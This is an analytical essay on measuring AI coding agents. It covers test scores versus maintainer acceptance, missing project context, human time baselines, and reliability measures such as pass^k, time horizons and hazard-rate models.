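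| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Mainly better code quality |

Tests and human review each miss some of the progress. Claude Opus 4 turned many outright failures into working but untidy code, which hardly changed how often reviewers accepted its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote tidier code, but the tests could not detect this improvement, and it passed them on only three more tasks. GPT-5 looks about as good as the two Claude models on the tests but much worse in human review.

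METR describes Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon based on tests as roughly seven times too long. That ratio is imprecise because SWE-bench Verified has only broad estimates of how long its tasks take people, and few long tasks, so the horizons rely on extrapolation.

### Whether acceptance rises as fast as test scores

A constant gap between test scores and acceptance rates would make models look more useful than they are, but it would not distort the rate of improvement. METR found some evidence that the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

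The adjusted and unadjusted results together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. The percentage scale explains roughly a quarter of this 9.6-point difference, because on the logistic curve an improvement that adds 28 points to a score near 58% adds only about 25 points to one near 33%.

The rest depends heavily on which models and projects are in the sample. Standard errors are in brackets:

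| Sample | Average gap, points | How much more slowly acceptance rose, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn tasks | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx tasks | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest tasks | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Every row of the table shows a gap between test scores and reviewers' acceptance rates, but not every row shows acceptance rising more slowly. Most of the difference in speed disappears when only the best models are counted, because that excludes GPT-5, a late release that did well on tests and badly in review. On scikit-learn tasks, acceptance rose faster than test scores, though the error is large. METR calls its finding on speed only suggestive, which seems right, because five models are too few to distinguish a steady rise from a single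 jump in early 2025 followed by a plateau.

According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, study co-author Joel Becker argues that even a large gap may not last, because AI capabilities double every three to six months, which quickly closes gaps of two to ten times. At that pace, a sevenfold gap would close in 2.8 doublings, or about 8 to 17 months. But this estimate holds only if the time horizon by maintainers' standards also doubles that quickly. The study's figures for that horizon, in order of model release, are 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes, which are too erratic to show whether it does.

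METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems. The review was also artificial in some ways, since the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks. All the agents used the same scaffold, and the newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

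### What newer models add

Later benchmarks include quality in the score, and newer models do better on them. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led on the 100 hardest tasks in FrontierCode with 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable. For example, version 1.1 gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, though that rule should lower scores if anything. A change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for minor faults, so the share of mergeable changes is at least as high as the score.

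Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has since raised the standard. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, and the same models score lower on it:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

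Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by 10 points on the old version and 28 on the new one. The apparent gap between two models can depend a great deal on how demanding the tasks and reviewers are.

These scores don't show whether quality is catching up with correctness, because FrontierCode combines the two. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reports them separately for 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Claude Fable 5.1 has a basic solve rate of 57.9% but a "tasteful" solve rate of 34.7%, so about 40% of its basic solutions fall short on quality. That is close to the share in METR's study, but the tasks and standards differ, so the similarity doesn't show that nothing has changed. The best tasteful solve rate is rising, though. Claude Fable 5 led with 29.1% when Snorkel AI introduced the benchmark. The company sells data to AI developers, and its "taste judge" compares each solution with the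 codebase and the reference solution, which could penalize good code that takes a different approach.

Grading by AI makes reviews cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but an AI grader, like a maintainer, can be too harsh. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this before testing any model. An AI judge scores each task's reference solution three times for clarity, design and fit with the project, and they discard the task if the solution fails. METR kept such tasks and divided the models' scores by 68%. Discarding them avoids applying the same correction to every model, but it also removes the tasks on which it is hardest to agree about quality. The best set-up solved 39.3% of the 242 remaining tasks.

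Automatic code analysis is even cheaper. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on a 300-task version of SWE-bench. Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Sonnet 4 solved 108, while V3.2 solved 133 and R1 solved 79. On tasks that both models in a pair solved, the analysis found no clear improvement in code quality.

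This is weak evidence that quality has stalled. CodeQL, one of the two analysis tools, found no difference in 66 of the 71 Claude pairs, and the other five were too few for a significant result even if all had favoured the same model. CodeQL also rated 50.5% of the human reference solutions as making the code worse, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% of the models' solutions. Maintainers had merged those human solutions, so the tool evidently measures something quite different from what they look for. Claude Opus 4.6 did write shorter fixes than Claude Sonnet 4, with a median of three changed lines instead of six, which a reviewer might well prefer.

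### Acceptance in live projects

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and found that projects had merged 71.5%. The rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% for Copilot. The overall rate isn't directly comparable with the 23% in METR's study, because people in live projects choose which jobs to give an agent and can ask for corrections before merging. Review may also be light, since half of the decisions on Codex's changes came within an hour.

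Acceptance also depends heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow code. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent changes accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. An agent's acceptance rate could therefore rise simply because more of its users work on projects that readily accept agent changes.

Comparing AI-assisted changes with human ones is useful only when the contributors are similar. Agents' pull requests generally do worse than human ones, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which this held for Claude Code even within the same authors and projects. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), however, the result depended on the contributor. Among the most established contributors, projects merged 89.7% of changes made without AI and 73.2% of those made with it. Among people who owned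 none of the project's code, AI-assisted changes were merged more often, at 84.8% compared with 78.4% for changes made without AI. Rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad, because many rejected agent changes duplicate other work or are abandoned by reviewers.

The rate at which live projects merge AI-written code is a poor measure of how fast models are improving. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that this rate peaked at 68.2% in the third of four quarters and then fell slightly, with no sustained change over time. If developers gave better models harder jobs, the rate could stay flat while the models improved.

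## Context that the model, the human baseline and the judge do not share

The maintainers who reviewed AI-written code knew their projects well, so they had context that the models lacked. Context is information that bears on a task but isn't in its written instructions. Kwa and colleagues describe how a maintainer fixing a bug can use past bugs to guess the cause, familiarity with the code to find it, and knowledge of the organisation's priorities to decide whether a quick patch will do.

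Missing context can distort judgments of a model. The model may fail because nobody gave it a fact that every colleague knows. The people timed to set the human baseline may lack the same fact, which makes the task look longer than it would be for a colleague. The person judging the output may not know what context the model was given.

### What nobody told the model

Benchmark tasks are usually described more fully than the tasks developers give coding agents. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. It found that 88% of the real requests did little more than state the problem, in the style of "this crashes on empty input, fix it", compared with only 7% of the benchmark descriptions.

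Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, without changing the underlying task or its reference solution. The pass rates of seven models fell by 6.4 points on average, and some models changed rank. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the pass rate by about 8 points. Including steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference, perhaps because an agent can often work them out.

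The loss is larger when more important details go missing. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) removed up to three kinds of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour, from SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages seemed to matter most, though the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. Kim and colleagues kept error messages when they rephrased their tasks, which may partly explain their smaller drop.

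The programming did not get harder in either experiment, so the drops come from missing information. Some of the loss may be unfair to the models, because a vaguer request allows more correct solutions but the tests still accept only those that match the original description.

Agents can recover much of the loss by asking questions. In Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues' *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a second model played the user and answered questions from the full description. When the instructions required agents to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Without such instructions, the models hardly ever asked. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled the gaps from its own knowledge of the project, so memorized material can make a model look better at coping with missing context.

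*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), sets a harder version of this test. Each task has three to five essential details removed or obscured, and an agent would discover most of these gaps only after starting work. With every detail supplied, four leading models from early 2026 solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 1% to 9%.

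That collapse exaggerates how bad the models were at asking for missing details, because an agent needed all of them to pass. The models uncovered 24% to 36% of the details. If an agent has a 35% chance of uncovering each of four details independently, it uncovers all four only 1.5% of the time. At 80% per detail, it would do so 41% of the time. Scores on a test like this could therefore stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise sharply, even if models get steadily better at asking.

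### Project rules

Some of the missing information concerns a project's own conventions. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 121 tasks both with tests and against the projects' own rules. Jinja, a Python library for generating web pages, requires a changelog entry for every code change. Qwen 3.5 Flash extended a Jinja feature and passed all 171 functional checks but didn't add the entry.

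This was typical. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the functional tests on 59.5% of the tasks, but it both passed them and followed every applicable rule on only 3.3%. He and colleagues then gave the agent rules that their software had extracted from each project. Its average compliance with rules about things like documentation, added tests and lists of changes rose from 34% to 49%. Its pass rate on the functional tests also rose, to 68.6%, but that increase could be due to chance.

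Many projects now keep guidance for agents in a file, often called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that files written by a project's developers raised success by 2.4% on average over 138 tasks, which was not statistically significant. However, an AI had first rewritten every task description to spell out the expected behaviour, so the files had less to add.

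Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable benefit either, in 288 runs with two agents on 17 tasks. Khatri looked at the failures that came closest to passing and concluded that the agents had lacked programming skill, not knowledge of the project. In one case the code should have renewed a login token in advance, but the agent only made it retry after a failure. This is the best evidence that agents often fail because they lack skill rather than context, but the sample is small. Khatri calculated that a study of this size would miss a true effect of 30 points 43% of the time.

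These results are compatible if project rules mostly concern things that functional tests don't check. Not knowing the rules would then explain little of a model's low benchmark score, but many of a maintainer's rejections.

### When the task gives the answer away

A task description can also contain too much information. The report for the username bug, for example, suggested the fix. Passing such a task shows that a model can follow a suggestion and edit the right file, but not that it can diagnose a fault.

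*SWE-Bench+* (2024) found 37 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (7.4%) where the issue or its GitHub discussion directly gave the solution. Agents normally see only the issue, so fewer tasks may give them the answer. But the share can be much higher among the tasks a weak agent solves. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis of 251 fixes by an early GPT-4 agent. For 32.67% of them, the description contained the complete solution.

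Easy passes like these matter less as models improve. The early GPT-4 agent scored 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified. If a model with that score passes all 37 tasks, they make up a third of its passes, compared with 9% for a model that scores 80.9%. Leaked solutions therefore make later progress look slower than it was, as overly lenient tests do.

### Whose two hours

METR measures a task's length by timing people with reasonable expertise in the relevant field. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein explains that timing people picked at random would not be very useful, because they don't do this kind of work. The people METR chooses have about five years of experience on average, but they are new to the task and generally get the same instructions as the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises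 readers to think of a "two-hour task" as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not someone who already knows the project.

This is a fair comparison for the model, which is also new to the project. But an employer who reads "two hours" will probably think of an experienced member of staff, who may be far quicker. Kwa and colleagues tested how much quicker, using real issues from one of METR's own code projects. Outside contractors attempted four issues that the project's maintainers had also fixed:

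| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 |

METR summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long. Even with the extra time, the contractor's fix for issue 8 needed changes before anyone could merge it.

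The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer under five minutes, so it should have been one of the easiest tasks, yet three models failed to complete it in 30 runs. Their failure is consistent with the contractor's time of an hour and a half, which is longer than the 50% time horizon of 39 minutes for o1, the best of the three models.

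Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the issues in the table, but the extra time was fairly steady, averaging 80 minutes. We'd expect this if newcomers mainly need a fixed amount of time to find their way around. On that assumption, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 40 minutes, and an eight-hour task would take nearly seven hours. Dividing by 5 to 18 instead would turn two hours into 7 to 24 minutes. Four short issues from one project can't settle which conversion is right, so we should be cautious about converting time horizons into maintainers' time. Longer tasks may also need more context, such as knowledge of old design decisions. METR designed most of its benchmark tasks to need little context, so the gap on those should be smaller.

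If the gap in completion time between newcomers and engineers who know the code were the same ratio at every task length, it would shift every model's time horizon by the same factor and would not affect the growth rate. If the gap is larger for short tasks, it can change the growth rate too. This may be true of SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR had newcomers do four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two tasks estimated at 1 to 4 hours, they took between two and three hours.

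Weaker models solve mostly short tasks, so understating the length of short tasks lowers their time horizons more than those of stronger models, which makes progress look faster than it is. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is why the time horizons of 2024 models doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks. Only six tasks were timed, so this explanation is plausible but weakly supported.

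### Messier tasks

Missing context is one of several ways real work is messier than a benchmark. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features they expected to be common in real work and difficult for models. These included environments that change on their own, mistakes that can't be undone, and scoring rules that the instructions leave unclear. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict.

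The tasks averaged 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15, so their result is little evidence about work of that kind. They may also have overestimated the effect, because they picked features they thought would make tasks harder for the models of the time.

Messiness did not seem to slow progress. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from early 2023 in both the cleaner and the messier half. So within this range, models may perform worse on real work but still improve at about the same rate.

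### What the judge cannot see

People often judge a model from a single output, such as finished code or a screenshot of a mistake, and may not know what the user asked for or which files and tools the model had. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) describes how a developer may start with an incomplete request, reject the agent's first design, add constraints, and only then arrive at a change that works. A reviewer who receives only the final code has to reconstruct this history, and could easily credit the model with a design that the user dictated or blame it for an odd choice that the user insisted on.

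The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and its developer can show only that success. If another model succeeds 90% of the time, a critic who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of finding a failure to post. A viewer who doesn't know how the developer and the critic chose their examples could easily conclude that the first model is better.

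Knowledge of the project makes judgements more consistent. When METR had people score the solutions to its internal issues, maintainers' scores had correlations of 88% to 91%, while contractors' had only 50% to 60%. The contractors also needed more than twice as long for each solution. Trinh and colleagues point out that an automated grader gives the same mark to an agent that happens to guess a missing requirement correctly as to one that asked.

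### One bug fix with and without the rule

In an invented example, an online shop's monthly sales totals wrongly include cancelled orders, and the bug report asks only for correct totals. The quickest fix is to delete the invoice whenever a customer cancels. But everyone at the company knows that nobody may delete an invoice, because the accountants need a complete record. A good fix keeps the invoice and leaves it out of the total.

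*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a failure in which code follows the request, matches the local style and passes the tests, but an expert then notices that it breaks an unwritten rule.

Suppose that a model attempts the fix several times with the bug report alone, and several times with the rule included. An engineer who knows the rule judges the results. There are four possible outcomes:

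| Report alone | Report and rule | What this says about the model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | It can write the fix. It lacked the rule and did not find it out. |
| Fails | Fails | The missing rule is not the whole explanation. The model probably lacks the skill, unless another fact is missing too. |
| Passes | Passes | It can write the fix. It either worked out the rule from the code or happened to choose a method that respects it. |
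| Passes | Fails | The extra text may have distracted it. If there were only a few attempts, this may just be chance. |

In He and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash met the full standard, passing the tests and following every rule, on 4 of the 121 tasks when it wasn't given the rules and on 10 when it was. Together with the published significance test, these totals imply that six tasks went from fail to pass, none went from pass to fail, four passed both times and 111 failed both times.

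The model may still have had the skill for those 111 tasks. The agent had to choose which of the supplied rules to read, some relevant rules may not have been supplied, and breaking even one meant failure. A clean test of that skill would put the relevant rule in the instructions.

Repeated attempts also matter. In Khatri's study, Claude passed one task twice in three attempts without guidance, once in three with the project's file, and never in three with a longer guide. This resembles the last row of the table, but nine attempts are too few to tell. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by running each task several times after removing a detail. It then sorts the tasks into those that agents always fail, those with varying results, and those where agents reliably work out what is missing.

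### Whether finding context is part of the job

One objection is that a good engineer who gets a vague request looks for what is missing or asks someone, so a model that does neither is less competent, however well it codes. Trinh and colleagues take this view and treat knowing when to ask as a skill in its own right. The Jinja case supports this view, because the rule was in the project's contribution guide and the agent had access to the whole project.

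The reply is weaker when nobody has written the information down and the agent has nobody to ask, because a newly hired engineer in that position would probably delete the invoices too.

A third version of the experiment would separate the two readings. The bug report would still omit the rule, but the agent could find it in a file or by asking a person. Skilled newcomers would attempt the task under the same conditions. If they usually discovered the rule and the model didn't, the failure would count against the model's competence. If they also missed it, the task would be underspecified.

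Studies that let models ask questions cover only the model's side of this comparison, and their results depend heavily on how hard it is to notice what's missing. On a set of tool-use tasks, Pu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% within three attempts when given full instructions, but 38.7% when two details were removed. Letting it ask a simulated user raised that to 80.6%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. In Trinh and colleagues' software tasks, where the gaps were harder to notice, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 69.1% with full information to 9.4% when it had to ask for what was missing.

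How to interpret the results depends on how the model will be used. Someone who plans to type one-line requests and accept the result should count every failure to ask for missing context as a failure. For judging whether a model can do the programming, its results with the context supplied are more informative, since writing down a rule usually takes little effort.

Training also seems to make models better at asking questions. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for relevant questions, both its questions and its pass rate improved, and the gains carried over between software and database tasks. In *Asking What Matters*, an even smaller model trained to ask questions led to as many solved tasks as GPT-5 did, with 41% fewer questions. Models could therefore become much more useful on vague requests without getting any better at programming, and a benchmark with complete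 descriptions would not show the improvement.

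## Succeeding half the time and succeeding every time

A user who wants to hand over a job without checking the result needs to know whether the model will get that job right, and an average pass rate is a poor guide to this. A model that scores 60% may solve the same 60% of the tasks every time, in which case the user can learn which jobs are safe to hand over. But it may instead have a 60% chance of solving each task, and then no job is safe to hand over unchecked.

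How reliable a model has to be depends on whether a person checks its work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable working alone. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because a failure would be serious and hard to spot. Even at 98%, a model that does 34 such tasks has about a 50% chance of failing at least one.

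### At least one success, or all of them

Running each task several times separates the two kinds of model. Researchers use "pass@k" for the share of tasks with at least one success in k attempts, and "pass^k" for the share with k successes in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a task and the attempts are independent, then for that task

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

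chance of success every time = p^k

and the benchmark's figures are the averages over all tasks. Here are three invented models with the same pass rate and five attempts at each task:

| Model | Average pass rate | At least one success in five | Success in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Always solves 60% of tasks, never solves the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
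| Always solves 40%, never solves 20%, even chance on the other 40% | 60% | 79% | 41% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that this pattern is general. When the chance of success varies around a fixed average, succeeding every time is more likely than the average suggests, and succeeding at least once is less likely.

The first measure suits a user who can reliably pick out the good attempt, for example with a thorough set of tests. The second suits work that nobody will check. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on a programming language for business software, runs every task five times and reports the share solved in all five. That is much more informative than an average, but five successes are weak evidence that a model never fails. A model that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of succeeding all five times.

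### A constant chance of failure

Reliability also depends on the length of the task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. In this model, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% time horizon.

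Take an agent that solves half of all one-hour tasks. A two-hour task amounts to two one-hour tasks in a row, and the agent has to get through both, so its chance is 25%. On a four-hour task it is about 6%, and on a half-hour task 71%. In general, for a task of length t and a 50% horizon of T50,

chance of success = 2^(−t / T50)

Solving this for the length at which the chance equals p gives the time horizon at any other success rate:

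horizon at p = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. As a check, three stretches of work that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the time. The 90% horizon is about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds.

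Ord suggested that long tasks have many steps, that failing any one of them can end the attempt, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

### The same ratio from the logistic curve

METR's success curve leads to a similar calculation. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4. Setting this equal to β(ln h − ln t) and solving for t gives

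80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

and the same steps for 99%, where the odds are 99 to 1, give h × (1/99)^(1/β). Ord's formula has one ratio for all agents, whereas here the ratio depends on β, the steepness of the curve. With β at 1, the 80% and 99% horizons are 1/4 and 1/99 of the 50% horizon. With a shallower curve, at β = 0.6, they are about 1/10 and 1/2,100.

The measured ratio has fallen in newer models. The 50% horizons below for the two newer models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and a March research note, METR (2026). The note also implies the last 80% figure. Thomas Kwa of METR gave the 42-minute figure in an online discussion, for a model he thought was Claude Opus 4.5.

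| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon by Ord's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 0.13 | 1 h 43 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 51 min |

Ord's formula was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its prediction for Opus 4.6 is more than three times too long. On the face of it, the newer models can often do very long tasks but are surprisingly unreliable on much shorter ones.

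Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from how METR fits the curve. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task that takes humans under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Errors in the human completion times probably also lower the 80% horizons.

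Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found a much larger source of uncertainty. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but at only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. The second figure is the relevant one for a user who can't tell in advance whether a task is unusually hard, but it may be far too low. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also allowed for varying difficulty and got 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects Moss's figure is so low because Moss included tasks whose human times are only guesses.

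Estimates of the 99% horizon are little more than speculation. For Opus 4.6, Ord's formula gives about 10 minutes, while a logistic curve through the two measured horizons gives 19 seconds. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

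### Whether the failure rate is really constant

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes, in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on:

chance of success = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is below 1, the rate falls over time, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical value at about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the recent measurements. The 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon.

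But Hamilton's curve fits the data no better than METR's, even though Ord says its 99% horizons are only a twentieth as long. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) had the same problem with a set of mathematical programming puzzles, where constant-failure and logistic curves gave similar rankings and roughly similar horizons. Curves that agree in the middle can differ widely at the ends, where there is little data.

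It's also doubtful that the falling rate describes what happens during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half 30 minutes, with a constant failure rate within each task. The average success rate is 59% on one-hour tasks and 47% on two-hour tasks. With a single constant rate, doubling the length would square the 59%, giving 35%. The average falls more slowly because the model has already failed most of the harder tasks, so nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier ones. Ord warned about this in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any logistic success curve with β of 1 or less, which includes the curves for both Opus models in the table above.

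Zhao also tested the idea that a long task is a short task plus more steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which every step used the previous result. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A longer task can therefore make the early steps harder, which Ord's formula doesn't allow for. The experiment was artificial, so the effect on real programming could be much larger or smaller.

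### Failures that repeat

METR normally runs each task six times. It reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model had an even chance of success on each of these tasks, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% of them.

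The same is true across models. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous. If the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on a task's length, about 60% would be unanimous. The 60% is much higher than 3% because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model, so its runs on them usually all succeed or all fail.

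One possible explanation is that runs launched together share some temporary fault, such as a server problem. Zhao compared runs from the same batch with runs from different batches and found no clear sign that those from the same batch agreed more often, though the test could easily miss a small effect. A more likely explanation is that some tasks suit a model better than others of the same length. For example, missing context could make every attempt at a task fail.

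### What this means for retrying and checking

GPT-5's results can be turned into a rough guide for users by assuming that the model has an even chance on the third of tasks where its results were mixed:

| | Even chance on every task | A third always, a third never, a third even |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five attempts | 97% | 66% |
| Success in all five | 3% | 34% |
| Next attempt succeeds after one failure | 50% | 17% |
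| Next attempt succeeds after two failures | 50% | 10% |
| Next attempt succeeds after one success | 50% | 83% |

Both columns have an average pass rate of 50%. In the second, which is closer to what METR observed, retrying soon stops being worthwhile. After two failures, it makes more sense to add context, split up the task or change something else than to run the same request again.

Retrying also requires a way to recognise success. Comparing attempts with one another can't replace a real check, because GPT-5 failed every time on about as many of these tasks as it solved every time.

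A model's successes tend to repeat, as its failures do. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who measured the length of task at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the attempts were independent and Ord's formula held, it would be four times shorter, because four attempts at a 15-minute task would carry the same risk as one attempt at an hour-long task. A team that gives a model the same kind of job every week can therefore learn a good deal by checking a few trials. It should still be careful when changing the request, because Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording the instructions can lower a model's success rate, and that some models are much more sensitive to this than others.

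### Whether reliability is improving

The most thorough attempt to answer this is by Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times per task on two benchmarks, neither of which tests coding. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks without known errors.

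Their overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- **Consistency** measures how similar the results, the steps taken and the costs are from run to run.
- **Robustness** measures how well a model copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.
- **Predictability** measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results.

Accuracy rose much faster than this reliability score, which over 24 months improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Its parts improved by different amounts. Newer models were noticeably better at stating how confident they should be, but their results were only slightly more consistent from run to run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues score severe errors separately, and they found that the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks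 much less often.

It may have become much safer to leave a model alone than these findings suggest, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made their measures independent of accuracy. If a model solves a task with probability p, the consistency of its results is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose an older model always solves 10% of the tasks, never solves 70%, and has an even chance on each of the other 20%. A newer one always solves 70%, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on each of the same 20%. Both have a consistency of 0.8, but the share of tasks solved five times out of five rises from about 11% to 71%.

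The score also leaves out some kinds of progress. Most models already coped well with faulty tools, for example, so they had little room to improve there. Agents also lose points for reaching the right answer by a different route, even though the route rarely matters for a bug fix.

Time horizons give a more favourable picture. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR still describes the two trends as very similar and expects similar trends at higher success rates. If so, models are becoming more reliable on tasks of a given length as quickly as they are taking on longer ones.

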